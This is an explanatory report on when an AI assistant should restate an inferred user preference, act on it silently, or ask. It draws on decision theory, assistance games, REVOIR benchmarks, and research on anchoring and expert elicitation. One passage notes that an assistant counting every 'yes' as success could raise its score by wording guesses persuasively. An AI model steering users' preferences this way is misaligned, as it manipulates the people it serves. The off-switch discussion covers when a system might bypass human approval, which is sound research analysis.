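# Should AI assistants restate what they think a user wants before acting?

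## What it means to restate a user's preferences

Requests to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude rarely contain everything the assistant needs to carry them out, so the assistant guesses the rest. An inferred preference is what an assistant concludes a user wants when the user hasn't said so. A restatement is when the assistant tells the user what it has concluded. Designers have to decide when an assistant should do this before acting, and whether it should then wait for a reply.

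Suppose a user types a request for a hotel in Lisbon, two nights, 3 to 5 May. The assistant can see the user's last six hotel bookings, and each time the user took one of the cheapest rooms on offer. It infers that price matters most to this person. It can now do any of four things:

- Act silently. It books a cheap, decently reviewed room and reports the booking, with no word about why it picked that one.
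- Act and mention the assumption: "I've booked a guesthouse at €70 a night, since price usually comes first for you." This is implicit confirmation. The assistant carries on and leaves it to the user to object.
- State the guess and wait: "It looks as though you care most about price. Is that right for this trip?" This is explicit confirmation. Nothing happens until the user accepts the guess or corrects it.
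- Ask an open question, one that proposes no answer: "What matters most to you in a hotel this time?"

Implicit confirmation takes none of the user's time when the guess is right, but the user can object only after the assistant has acted. That matters much more if the assistant has booked a non-refundable room than if it has only drawn up a list of hotels. Explicit confirmation requires a short reply every time, and an open question requires a longer one, so whether to ask at all depends on how often the guess is wrong and how serious a mistake would be.

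It can be hard to tell implicit confirmation from silence. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model that checks whether an assistant's reply acknowledges a user's preference. The reply can mention the preference openly ("Since you mentioned you prefer...") or take it for granted, such as by recommending non-electric cars "based on your preference" in answer to a question about cars. But the checking model must quote the sentence that gives the preference, or answer no if it finds none. By that standard, choosing a cheap room in Lisbon without explanation is a silent act, even if the reasoning would be obvious to anyone who had seen the earlier bookings.

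Some research systems already have rules for when to act, suggest or ask. The film-booking assistant in *MAESTRO* (2026) has instructions to act when the user's intent is clear, to suggest when a preference points to a best match that the user hasn't chosen, and to ask when several options remain and nothing the user has said separates them. A preference can therefore justify sorting the options without authorising the assistant to select the top one. In Lisbon, the assistant could list the cheapest hotels first without asking, but it would need the user's approval before booking. That approval confirms the hotel but not the reason for choosing it. Someone may accept the cheapest guesthouse because it is round the corner from a friend's flat. If the assistant then records "cares most about price", it has misunderstood the user's preference even though it booked the right place.

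### Tasks, preferences and permissions

An assistant restates a preference when it tells a user what it thinks they care about, such as "You care most about price." The user never wrote that, so they have to think about past trips and this one to judge it. "Two nights, 3 to 5 May" restates the task, and anyone can check it against the dates the user typed. "Shall I pay €140 for this room now?" asks permission for an action, which the user may refuse for reasons unrelated to taste, such as a card near its limit.

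The dispute over whether assistants should restate what they think a user wants is about restating preferences, as distinct from checking the task or asking permission. Checking the task is mostly about whether the assistant read the request accurately. Asking permission is about control, and users differ in how much they want to keep. *PrefIx* (2026), a study of how agents can adapt to the people they work for, describes one user who wants the agent to wait for an explicit go-ahead before acting and another who wants to approve any switch of tools. Such a user might insist on approving every purchase but have no patience for a conversation about what they value in a hotel.

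An assistant often checks several things in one question: "I'll book the cheapest hotel for 3 to 5 May, all right?" A yes could mean that the dates are correct, that price does come first, or only that the user wants the booking done, so counting every yes as a confirmed preference would give too high a total.

### Where the guess comes from

A request can itself be evidence of preferences the user hasn't stated. Linguists call what a speaker conveys without saying it implicature, and *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) treats it as a practically important part of how people communicate with AI systems. For example, a user who asks for a hotel "within walking distance of the conference" is probably also implying that they don't want to take taxis. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, separates a user's immediate desires from the final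 goals behind them and from "background desiderata", the unstated standards a good answer should meet. One example is a programmer who would not want the assistant to switch to a different coding language. Anthropic adds that users might not mention such standards even if asked to spell out their goals, which is a reason not to rely on open questions. A traveller who takes a private bathroom for granted will not list it when asked what matters most, but will object to a restatement that says "you don't mind sharing a bathroom".

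Past choices are a second source of evidence about what a user wants, and assistants now have access to many of them. *Rehoboam by Accident* (Zinner, 2026) describes Personal Intelligence, a feature Google introduced in January 2026 that lets people connect its Gemini assistant to their email, photographs, YouTube and search history. Josh Woodward, who runs the Gemini app, demonstrated it with a story about buying tyres for the family minivan. Gemini found the family's road trips to Oklahoma in their photographs and used them to recommend an all-weather set. The recommendation may well have been good, but holiday photographs show where a family drives, and only indirectly what it wants from a tyre. Bookings are more direct evidence of preferences, but they too reflect a person's circumstances as well as their tastes. A traveller who booked six cheap rooms may care most about price, or may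 have had an employer who capped the nightly rate.

An assistant's stored memory, the notes it keeps from earlier conversations, can mix things the user said with things the assistant concluded, and after a few months the two may look alike. OpenAI addressed this in October 2026 when it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives the general reason for the revision, which is that models taking more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI wants its models to keep what a user said separate from what the model inferred, and not to turn a request made in one setting into a standing preference unless the user says so. An inferred preference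 must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. When something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, the model should disclose its assumption or ask. OpenAI concedes that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", so these rules describe its aims and aren't evidence of how ChatGPT behaves.

They also don't settle the cases in between. KIberblick repeats OpenAI's example of an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user when the payee's bank details have changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. That seems true of the bill-paying agent, since hardly anyone would want it to skip the check. The Lisbon hotel is harder because the evidence is decent, the subject is not sensitive, and a mistake would leave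 the user with a dull weekend and a €140 loss.

Whatever the source, the assistant needs some way to hold what it has concluded. A preference model is anything that lets it predict which of several options a particular user would choose. It can be a list of short sentences, as in *MAESTRO*, where a typical entry reads "Prefers evening showtimes." It can also be a formula. For hotels a simple one would be

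score = (b × guest rating) − (a × price) − (c × minutes from the centre),

where a, b and c are weights that the assistant estimates from past bookings, and the hotel with the highest score is the predicted choice. "You care most about price" is then a rough translation of the finding that price differences, multiplied by a, do most to decide the ranking. One can test such a model by estimating the weights from five of the six bookings and checking whether they predict the sixth, which is then a held-out choice.

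Putting a preference into a sentence loses detail. The instructions in *MAESTRO* address one kind of loss by requiring the assistant to keep the qualifier when a preference depends on another choice, because dropping it turns a conditional preference into an unconditional one. Perhaps the Lisbon user takes cheap rooms when travelling alone and comfortable ones with family. A preference model could represent that difference correctly, but the restatement "you care most about price" would still be false for a family trip.

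### What a user's yes might mean

The usual argument for restating a guess assumes that users know things the assistant doesn't and will speak up when a guess conflicts with what they know. For example, an assistant might guess that a user wants a cheap hotel room because they have booked cheap rooms before. The user knows that those rooms were for solo travel and that this trip is for an anniversary, so they would correct the guess once they saw it.

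*Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) formalizes this picture. The assistant starts with some explicit information, E, and talks to a simulated user, a language model that plays a user with assigned preferences so that researchers can train or test an assistant without recruiting people. The simulated user has both E and some implicit information, I, that the assistant cannot see. The assistant may ask up to five questions, and must then produce its final output from its best estimate of I. In *AcCoRD* (2026), some preferences are labeled "only reveal if mentioned", and the simulated user is supposed to withhold them until the assistant raises the subject, for instance by proposing a product that touches on it. Real people do something similar when they forget to ask for a quiet room until they see a hotel above a bar. In both designs, the hidden preference exists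 before the conversation starts, and the only uncertainty is whether the user will reveal it.

Research on human judgement gives reason to doubt that people always have a fixed preference to report. In *The Construction of Preference* (2006), a volume they edited, Lichtenstein and Slovic ask whether people know what they want or must sometimes construct a preference when asked, using whatever cues are available. The main evidence comes from preference reversals, in which two ways of asking that should produce the same ranking produce different ones. In the standard demonstration, people compare a bet with a good chance of a small prize to a bet with a small chance of a large prize. Many choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. If they were recalling a fixed ranking, their choices and prices should agree. Slovic had already concluded, in a 1995 article with the same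 title, that preferences are often "constructed—not merely revealed" when someone elicits them, and that they shift with how the problem is described and what form the answer takes.

Such preferences may not last, either. Findings by Simon and colleagues (2008) suggest that people construct preferences to suit the decision at hand and aren't bound by them in later decisions. If so, a user who agrees in May that price comes first for a trip to Lisbon may have told the assistant very little about what they will want for a trip in September.

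A restatement shows the user the assistant's own guess. The best-known account of how this could affect the user's answer is *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), which describes adjustment from an anchor as one of three mental shortcuts that usually serve people well but lead to systematic errors. A person estimating a number starts from a value already at hand and adjusts it. *Judgmental Heuristics*, a textbook table from Macmillan, gives the example of estimating what percentage of the world's nations is African, and notes that even irrelevant starting values influence the answer because people often adjust too little. In the wider sense that matters for assistants, anchoring is the pull of any value or guess a person has seen on the answer they then give. "You usually spend about €70 a night" is an anchor in the original, numerical sense. Experiments on stated guesses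 are needed to show whether a non-numerical restatement, such as "You care most about price", has the same effect.

Anchoring and construction are separate ideas. People's estimates of the share of nations in Africa drift towards an anchor even though the question has a correct answer, while the betting reversals occur without a suggested answer. Anchoring and construction may combine when an assistant restates a user's preferences. A user who has never considered how much a shorter walk to the centre is worth might read "you care most about price", find it plausible and say yes. The same user might also have agreed with "you care most about location". If so, the guess helped produce the agreement that the assistant then counts as evidence for the guess.

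Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, give some reason to think that many users arrive without a settled view. They studied how people take subjective personal questions to language models, such as whether to quit a job or stay in a relationship. In 68,000 prompts from public usage data, they found that people increasingly handed over such judgements and decisions between 2023 and 2026. They also analysed 140,000 prompts that 52 participants donated from their own histories. Participants were often unaware of how much they did this, and expressed dissatisfaction once they saw the analysis. The study didn't measure the effect of restating preferences, and booking a hotel is very different from deciding whether to stay in a relationship, but the findings suggest that the first hypothesis will fit some requests much better than others. A traveller with a feather allergy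 already knows what to report, while one asked to weigh a river view against €30 may be working out a preference for the first time.

The second hypothesis doesn't make silence the safe choice either. An assistant that books the cheap room without mentioning its guess imposes that guess more completely than one that mentions it. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants undermines that person's agency. It wants its models to help users reflect without treating a predicted decision as one the user has made. An open question doesn't reveal the assistant's guess, but its wording can still shape the preference a user forms while answering. Carenini and Poole raised this issue with AI researchers in *Constructed Preferences and Value-focused Thinking* in 2002, when preference elicitation was a specialist topic and few people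 had an assistant to talk to.

Researchers could test the two hypotheses by having the assistant tell a random half of a group of similar users that they care most about price, and the other half that they care most about location. The first hypothesis predicts that users' corrections will bring the two halves to much the same answers, while the second predicts that each half will lean towards what it read.

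### The four possible results

When an assistant states a guess and waits, the guess is either right or wrong, and the user either accepts it or changes it.

| | User accepts | User changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Guess is right | Right and accepted | Right but changed |
| Guess is wrong | Wrong and accepted | Wrong and corrected |

Suppose an assistant planning a trip to Lisbon tells the user, "You care most about price." If that is true and the user confirms it, the check takes a few seconds and changes nothing. If the trip is an anniversary and the user says so, the assistant can correct its guess. But a user who does care most about price may start to doubt it on seeing it in writing, perhaps because it sounds mean, and ask for a smarter place that they later regret paying for. That user would have been better off if the assistant had acted on its guess without restating it. Finally, a user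 on an anniversary trip may agree without thinking and get the guesthouse. The assistant then has a mistaken preference that the user appears to have approved, and it may store it for next time.

An observer needs a standard for "right" that does not depend on the user's reply to sort real cases into this table. Under the first hypothesis, that standard is what the user wanted before the exchange. If the user formed the preference during the exchange, there may have been no definite earlier preference to match, and the observer needs another standard, such as held-out choices or similar users' answers to an open question.

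Users' replies alone do not show how many restatements were right or how many of the wrong ones users caught. In an invented example, an assistant makes 100 restatements, 80 right and 20 wrong. Users accept 78 of the right ones and change 2, and they accept 12 of the wrong ones and correct 8. The detection rate, the share of wrong restatements that users notice and correct, is 40%. A second assistant makes 90 right restatements and 10 wrong ones. Users accept all the right ones and correct all the wrong ones, so the detection rate is 100%. Both assistants' logs contain 90 acceptances and 10 changes.

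## Theory: when a check is worth its cost

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, showed how probability thresholds can determine when a program should act on a guess about its user and when it should ask first. He used them in LookOut, a program that read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. LookOut could then do nothing, ask whether the user wanted an appointment, or open the calendar and fill in the appointment.

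Leaving questions aside, there are four possible outcomes, because the user either wants the service or doesn't, and the program either acts or doesn't. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1. If p is the probability that the user wants the service, the expected utility of acting is

p × (utility of a wanted action) + (1 − p) × (utility of an unwanted action),

and a matching formula gives the expected utility of doing nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wanted action is worth 1 and an unwanted one 0, while doing nothing is worth 0.4 if the user wanted help and 0.8 if not. Acting is then worth p and doing nothing is worth 0.8 − 0.4p, so the program should act when p is above 0.57.

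Asking first is usually less annoying than opening an unwanted calendar window, but it takes longer than opening a wanted one. If asking is worth 0.9 when the user wants the service and 0.6 when they don't, there are now two thresholds for p, the probability that they want it. The program should do nothing when p is below about 0.29, ask when p is between 0.29 and 0.86, and act when p is higher.

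The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted window is more disruptive when the user is absorbed in something else, so the program should need more confidence before opening one. A user in a hurry loses more by not getting help, which lowers the threshold. LookOut users could set the utilities or the thresholds themselves. In one mode, an animated character asked for permission at moderate confidence, which is explicit confirmation. At high confidence, it said it had prepared an appointment and then showed it, which is closer to implicit confirmation. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar to the relevant week, so even a vague guess saved the user some work.

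In this scheme, the two utilities for asking have to cover everything that follows from the question, including a mistaken answer. Mistaken answers are a small worry with scheduling, since people generally know whether they want a meeting in their calendar, but a bigger one when the assistant asks what somebody values in a hotel.

### Sharing a goal without knowing it

Later work modeled the assistant's uncertainty more generally. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the assistance game, in which a person and an assistant receive the same reward, but only the person knows what produces it. A "static" parameter, θ, represents the person's preferences. The assistant has a probability distribution over the possible values of θ and updates it by watching what the person does. Because the two share a reward, the assistant gains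 from learning and the person gains from teaching, without a separate reward for asking questions.

In one example, a robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If the robot considers every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely, its best choice is 50 of each, worth 50. If it could learn θ first, it would make 90 of one item when the person preferred that item strongly enough, and its expected reward would be about 68. The difference, about 18, is the value of information, which is the expected improvement in the outcome from learning something before acting. A question that reveals θ is worth asking if asking it reduces the reward by less than that.

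*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes a move that closely resembles explicit confirmation. A robot can act, switch itself off, or tell the human what it plans to do and wait. If the human always allows helpful actions and blocks harmful ones, waiting is never worse than acting, because the helpful actions still happen and the harmful ones don't. The theorem leaves out the time the human spends responding, and it covers approval of an action, not of the reasons behind it.

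The result changes if the human makes mistakes. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. More generally, a robot that is fairly sure its action is good can do better by going ahead than by consulting someone who often blocks good actions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot has a reason to defer only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. Whether an assistant should check therefore depends on how reliable the human's reply is, as well as on how unsure the assistant is.

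### A rule for acting, restating or asking

The model below is new to this report and much simpler than an assistance game. An assistant's guess about what the user wants is right with probability p. If the guess is wrong and nobody corrects it, the user loses L minutes. A check takes the user c minutes, and users catch a wrong guess with probability d, the detection rate.

Acting without a check costs (1 − p)·L on average. Checking costs c, plus (1 − p)·(1 − d)·L for the errors that users miss. Subtracting one from the other shows that the check beats acting when

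(1 − p)·d·L > c.

The left side is the value of information from the check. It shrinks as the guess becomes more reliable, as mistakes become less serious and as users become less attentive.

A check can also do harm. If it leads users to change a fraction f of the correct guesses to something worse, at a cost of L each time, the check must satisfy a stricter condition:

(1 − p)·d·L > c + p·f·L.

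Suppose booking the wrong hotel in Lisbon wastes 30 minutes of the user's time. A restatement such as "You care most about price, is that right?" takes 15 seconds, or 0.25 minutes, and users catch half of the wrong restatements. An open question takes 2 minutes to answer but uncovers 95% of the errors. If neither check turns a correct guess into a wrong one, the average time lost, in minutes, is as follows.

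| Chance that the guess is right | Act | Restate and wait | Ask an open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 9.00 | 4.75 | 2.45 |
| 90% | 3.00 | 1.75 | 2.15 |
| 99% | 0.30 | 0.40 | 2.02 |

With these numbers, asking the open question is best when p is below about 0.87, because the guess is then poor enough to justify taking two minutes of the user's time. Restating is best from there to about 0.983, when the assistant is confident but not certain, and acting is best above that.

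That range depends heavily on the detection rate. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), people picked the better of two AI responses and noticed only 9% of the time when researchers swapped their choice. If users caught wrong restatements at that rate, restating would never be the best option here. The open question would be best below about 0.93, and acting would be best above it. The detection rate for restatements is probably higher than 9%, because people are likely to look harder at a claim about their own holiday than at unfamiliar text they are rating for pay.

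The result is even more sensitive to spoiled guesses. With d back at 0.5, if restatements lead users to abandon 2% of correct guesses and open questions lead them to abandon none, the range in which restating is best shrinks to between about 0.91 and 0.95. At 3%, restating is never best. An assistant with a good model of its user restates far more right guesses than wrong ones, so a small anchoring or second-guessing effect could matter more than the seconds a user spends reading.

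Now suppose the room has free cancellation and a wrong booking takes only 2 minutes to fix. The open question is never worthwhile, since it takes as long as fixing the mistake. Restating beats acting only when p is below 0.75. But the user has to notice the mistake to fix it. If one wrong booking in ten goes unnoticed until arrival and still loses the user 30 minutes, the average loss rises to 4.8 minutes, and restating beats acting when p is below about 0.90. The user will probably notice an unsuitable hotel at some point, but may never notice a false entry in the assistant's memory, even though they could delete it in seconds.

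If an assistant will store a preference such as "cares most about price" and use it for the next ten bookings, one correction could prevent several mistakes. It therefore makes sense to check a guess before storing it, even when the same guess would be safe to use once without checking. But if the user mistakenly confirms a wrong guess, the assistant would repeat the same mistake in later bookings.

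### Estimating the value of a question

Real assistants must choose among more than two guesses about what a user wants. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the rule to language models. The model estimates the expected utility of its best action now and of its best action after each possible answer to a question. The value of the question is the average difference across the answers, and the model asks only if this exceeds the cost of asking. To keep the calculation manageable, the researchers allowed only yes/no and multiple-choice questions.

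One of their tasks resembles the Lisbon booking. The model sees a user's choices in five rounds of flight selection, may ask about preferences, and then predicts which of three new flights the user will pick. In another task, the model identifies either an animal, for a reward of 1, or a disease, for a reward of 10. With the same penalty per question, it asked more questions about the disease. In 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives.

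In one set of tests with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, the method scored −0.96 when the penalty for asking questions was highest, while a model that asked nothing scored 0. An accurate calculation would have led it to stop asking, so it presumably overestimated the value of its questions. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals and less so for diseases. An assistant following the worked example above would have to distinguish a 97% chance of being right from a 99% chance, and such estimates may not be precise enough for that.

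Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, developed a more flexible method in September 2026. They call it REVOIR, and it treats the conversation as an assistance game. It works like this:

1. A language model writes several hypotheses about what the user wants and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. Scaled to add up to 1, the scores become weights.
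2. The model drafts an answer or plan and estimates how well it would serve the user under each hypothesis. The weighted average, minus any cost to the user, is the value of acting now.
3. The model writes some possible questions. For each question and hypothesis, it simulates the reply of a user with that intent, revises the weights, and estimates how good its action would be after that reply. The average, minus the cost of reading and answering, is the value of asking.
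4. If asking has the higher value, the model asks its best question and starts again with the real reply. Otherwise it acts.

For example, suppose the assistant gives a weight of 0.7 to "price matters most" and 0.3 to "location matters most". A cheap guesthouse would score 0.9 if price matters most and 0.3 if location does, for a weighted average of 0.72. A central hotel would score 0.4 and 0.9, for an average of 0.55. Without asking, the assistant should choose the guesthouse. If a question reliably revealed which hypothesis was true, the assistant could always choose the option that scores 0.9. The question is therefore worth 0.9 − 0.72 = 0.18, and the assistant should ask it if it costs less than that.

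Many other methods choose questions by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about what the user wants. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses it to rate the questions an agent asks when a tool call fails for lack of information. Used alone, this measure can favour questions whose answers would not change what the assistant does. Suppose a traveller to Lisbon is equally likely to be going for work or for pleasure, and the same hotel is best in both cases. Asking about the purpose of the trip removes one bit of uncertainty but does not change the choice of hotel. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the traveller needs step-free access, which the hotel lacks. Asking about that removes only about half a bit, but if booking the wrong hotel wastes 30 minutes, the answer saves 3 minutes on average.

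### Results on ambiguous questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a collection of 2,000 ambiguous questions. For example, a question about who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street* could refer to the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. A simulated user who knew the intended meaning answered the assistant's questions, and another model scored the assistant's final answers from 0 to 1.

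With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, answering immediately scored 0.49. REVOIR scored 0.54 after an average of two questions and 0.55 after between five and six. The same model scored 0.62 when it had the right answer and only had to reword it. A version of REVOIR aimed at information gain asked up to nine questions and never passed 0.54. The highest score, 0.56, came from a method that sampled 20 responses and took a vote on whether to ask, but it processed more than three times as much text as REVOIR. These differences in accuracy are modest, and REVOIR's main advantage was in deciding when to stop asking.

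In a second variant, the user could correct a wrong answer. REVOIR adds the benefit of a likely correction to the value of acting, so it should ask less, and it generally did. At one setting of its word budget, it went from 5.2 questions per conversation to 2.4 questions and 1.2 corrections, and its score rose slightly. For the alternatives, questions and corrections together outnumbered the questions they had asked when the user couldn't correct them. REVOIR's drop in questions agrees with the simple rule, in which a check is less worthwhile when mistakes do less harm.

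Ordinary reasoning models were poor at choosing whether to ask or answer, and more time to think doesn't necessarily make a model more likely to check its guess. When the researchers told GPT-5.4-mini to reason and then either ask or answer, it asked very few questions at any reasoning effort above "low", and its answers did not consistently improve. The researchers suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer and gave little thought to whether a question would help. Other models followed similar trends, but all of them were small or fairly old, and the strongest models of late 2026 may behave differently.

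Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite covered several interpretations instead of asking which one the user meant. When asked about Santa, it listed the actors in four versions of the story. Its direct answers scored higher than any of the question-asking methods, partly because the scoring didn't penalise length. Covering every interpretation is sensible when the user can skim a list. An assistant that has to book one hotel can't act on every interpretation, but it could show the user a cheap hotel and a central one.

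### Results on household preferences

The second test is closer to restating preferences. In *ADAPT*, Patel, Puig and colleagues (2025) built a simulated kitchen in which an agent carries out eight breakfast tasks, such as making an omelette, for 16 invented people. Each person has about 14 preferences, for example for non-dairy milk or for drinks served before food, and five or six apply to a typical task. The agent doesn't see the preferences but can question a simulated user who knows them. A program then checks how many of the relevant preferences the agent satisfied.

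The results for people whose preferences the methods had not seen before were as follows.

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 29% | 0 |
| Reason, then ask or act | 37% | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuned policy for asking questions | 43% | 9.5 |
| Ask before every action | 51% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, without examples | 50% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, with examples of other people's preferences | 56% | 2.0 |
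| Know all the preferences from the start | 65.5% | 0 |

For people already in the set of examples, REVOIR satisfied 59% and the fine-tuned policy 44%. REVOIR therefore did 13 to 15 percentage points better while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. The agent that asked before every action wasted many of its questions on things it could have checked itself, such as whether the stove was on medium heat. The agent that knew every preference still failed a third of the time, through mistakes that even perfect answers can't fix, such as forgetting to butter the toast.

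The 59% figure should be read with caution because REVOIR's examples included the true preferences of the people it was serving. The 56% for new people is a fairer estimate. How REVOIR stored its guesses also mattered a lot. The best versions gave each possible preference its own probability. Versions that weighed complete profiles of a person satisfied only 33% to 36% without examples, about the same as the simpler methods. So comparing the value of asking with the value of acting doesn't explain the whole improvement.

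For this task, REVOIR instructed the model to avoid yes/no questions and prefer open ones. The results are good evidence that a couple of well-chosen open questions can be more useful than twenty indiscriminate ones, but they don't show what would have happened if the agent had asked, "You don't take dairy, is that right?"

### Users who can't be anchored

All these results depend on users who know what they want. The simulated user for the ambiguous questions has a written statement of what it meant and must answer only from that. In the kitchen, the simulated user has a written list of preferences. If a person on the list is flexible about something, it picks an option but must also tell the agent that others would do. A real user with no settled view might not tell the agent this.

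The assumption goes back to the "static" θ of 2016, and theorists still use it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (July 2026) also defines the objective as known to the human and unknown to the robot. This assumption fits the traveller with a feather allergy better than the one who is still deciding how much a river view is worth.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR with inattentive users by making the simulated user give a dismissive reply, such as "Just go with your best guess," 20% of the time. REVOIR kept most of its advantage. But a dismissive reply is obviously uninformative. A mistaken yes is worse because it makes the assistant more confident in a wrong guess. *The Off-Switch Game* allows for mistaken approvals, but it treats them as random errors that become rarer as the stakes rise. Anchoring would bias the errors towards whatever the assistant had just proposed.

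In a small study, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also asked people to play the user. Participants read recorded conversations with the intended meaning in front of them and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user on 72 of 89 answers, but accepted 10 of the 18 it had rejected, often because an answer looked satisfactory even though it conflicted with the intended meaning. They also rejected seven answers it had accepted, so the simulated user wasn't simply stricter. Still, if people can miss a conflict with a meaning they have just read, they may well fail to notice when an answer conflicts with a preference they have never put into words.

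The existing theory could account for some of this. REVOIR simulates a reply under each hypothesis, so its simulated users could be made to agree too readily. If both the price-minded and the location-minded traveller would say yes to "You care most about price", the yes wouldn't change the weights, and restating would have no value. The method would then favour an open question or silence. To do this well, it would need estimates of how often real people agree with a wrong guess and how the wording affects them.

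Preferences that form during the conversation are harder to account for. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) discusses models in which people don't know their own preferences at first, but these models still assume that a true preference exists to be discovered. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction partly constructs preferences, so that an assistant helps produce the signals it is trying to satisfy. In such cases, the user may not yet have a preference for the assistant's guess to match, which would leave p, the probability that the guess is right, undefined.

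*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the mathematics to people whose preferences change in response to an AI system. It shows that methods which assume fixed preferences can reward a system for influencing people in ways they may not want. An assistant that counted every yes as a success would have this problem, since it could improve its score by wording its guesses more persuasively. The paper also compares eight definitions of what such a system should aim for and finds that each either permits undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious.

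## Experiments in which people correct what was inferred about them

The theory of when to check a guess depends on how people respond when someone states a conclusion about them. Statisticians have decades of experience with this from expert elicitation, in which they turn what an expert knows about an uncertain quantity into a probability distribution. Few experts can draw such a distribution unaided, but they can usually give a few judgements, such as the value that the quantity is equally likely to fall above or below. The statistician fits a curve to these judgements, and the curve implies many things that the expert never said and may not believe.

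*On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* (2008) describes the usual safeguard, a feedback stage. The statistician shows the expert some of what the curve implies, such as the two values that divide it into three equally likely parts, and asks whether the expert wants to revise or add to the original judgements. The best form of feedback depends on the field, the time available and the expert's background, according to *Prior Elicitation for Generalised Linear Models and Extensions* (2023). Some sceptics think elicitation can't or shouldn't be done. Garthwaite, Kadane and O'Hagan (2005) replied in *Statistical methods for eliciting probability distributions* that in practice it brings statisticians closer to their clients and to subject experts.

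*Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes* (2017) describes an expert estimating how long it would take to translate pages of a book into Arabic. From the expert's judgements, the statistician calculated a 90% interval of 12 to 23 minutes for the fifth-quickest page in a hundred. The expert thought those times were too long, changed the judgements until the results looked right, and then agreed that the resulting curve was reasonable. The mistake was presumably easier to spot in minutes than in the original judgements, which included percentages used to estimate variance. An assistant might likewise restate a consequence of its guess about what the user wants. "You'd take a €70 room half an hour out over a €95 one in the centre" is easier to judge than "You care most about price."

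SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, is a widely used procedure that ends with a feedback stage. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes using it in July 2014 with five experts, who had to estimate how the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over in the UK would change by 2035. It works like this:

1. Each expert privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, then a median, then the quartiles, which with the median divide the range into four equally likely parts.
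2. The experts reveal their judgements and discuss why they differ.
3. They agree on the probabilities that a rational, impartial observer would assign after hearing the discussion.
4. The facilitator fits a curve and points out what it implies, and the experts can revise their probabilities.

In 2014 the group dropped the first curve because it was symmetrical, unlike their judgements. The second curve implied that the rate had no chance of falling by more than 2%. O'Hagan pointed this out, but the experts accepted the curve anyway because they thought such a fall unlikely enough to ignore. They meant that the curve was close enough for their purpose, which is probably what many people mean when they say yes to an assistant.

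SHELF facilitators suggest no values while experts are making their private judgements, because the first number people see can affect their answers. On ten training courses, O'Hagan asked people how likely it was that more than 8 million people in England and Wales had given their religion as Muslim in the 2011 census, and how likely it was that more than 2 million had. About 90 people answered in each order, and those who saw the 8 million figure first gave higher probabilities on both questions. An assistant could follow SHELF's order by asking an open question and then restating what it concludes from the answer, rather than opening with "You care most about price, is that right?"

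Practitioners mostly assume that feedback is valuable. The documentation for *elicito* (2025), a software package for elicitation, describes feedback as essential. But evidence that it makes experts' distributions more accurate is hard to find. A proper test would need many experts, randomly assigned to different procedures, and the true values, which O'Hagan says rarely become known.

The user study for *PriorWeaver* (2025), another elicitation tool, is encouraging but doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. Participants reported that their final distributions matched their knowledge better than those they had made with a simpler tool. But both tools let them inspect the predictions, so seeing the predictions can't explain the difference. Five participants judged the predictions by whether most fell within ranges they had already given. This check catches errors in turning judgements into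 a curve, but not mistaken judgements.

### Patients and their stated values

Medicine has many more randomised trials. Patient decision aids, which explain treatment options on paper or online, often include a values clarification method, an exercise that helps patients work out what matters to them. For *Clarifying Values* (2021), Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues screened 30,648 records and found 33 articles on randomised trials of 43 such methods. Earlier reviews, including a 2016 review by Witteman and others, favoured explicit exercises, such as worksheets and ratings, over simply describing the options or encouraging people to think about their values.

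The outcome closest to this topic is the values-incongruent choice, in which someone picks an option that conflicts with what they said mattered to them. Explicit exercises made such choices less common by 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 6) and reduced decisional conflict, the feeling of being torn or unsure, by 0.2 standard deviations. Both effects are small but fairly well established.

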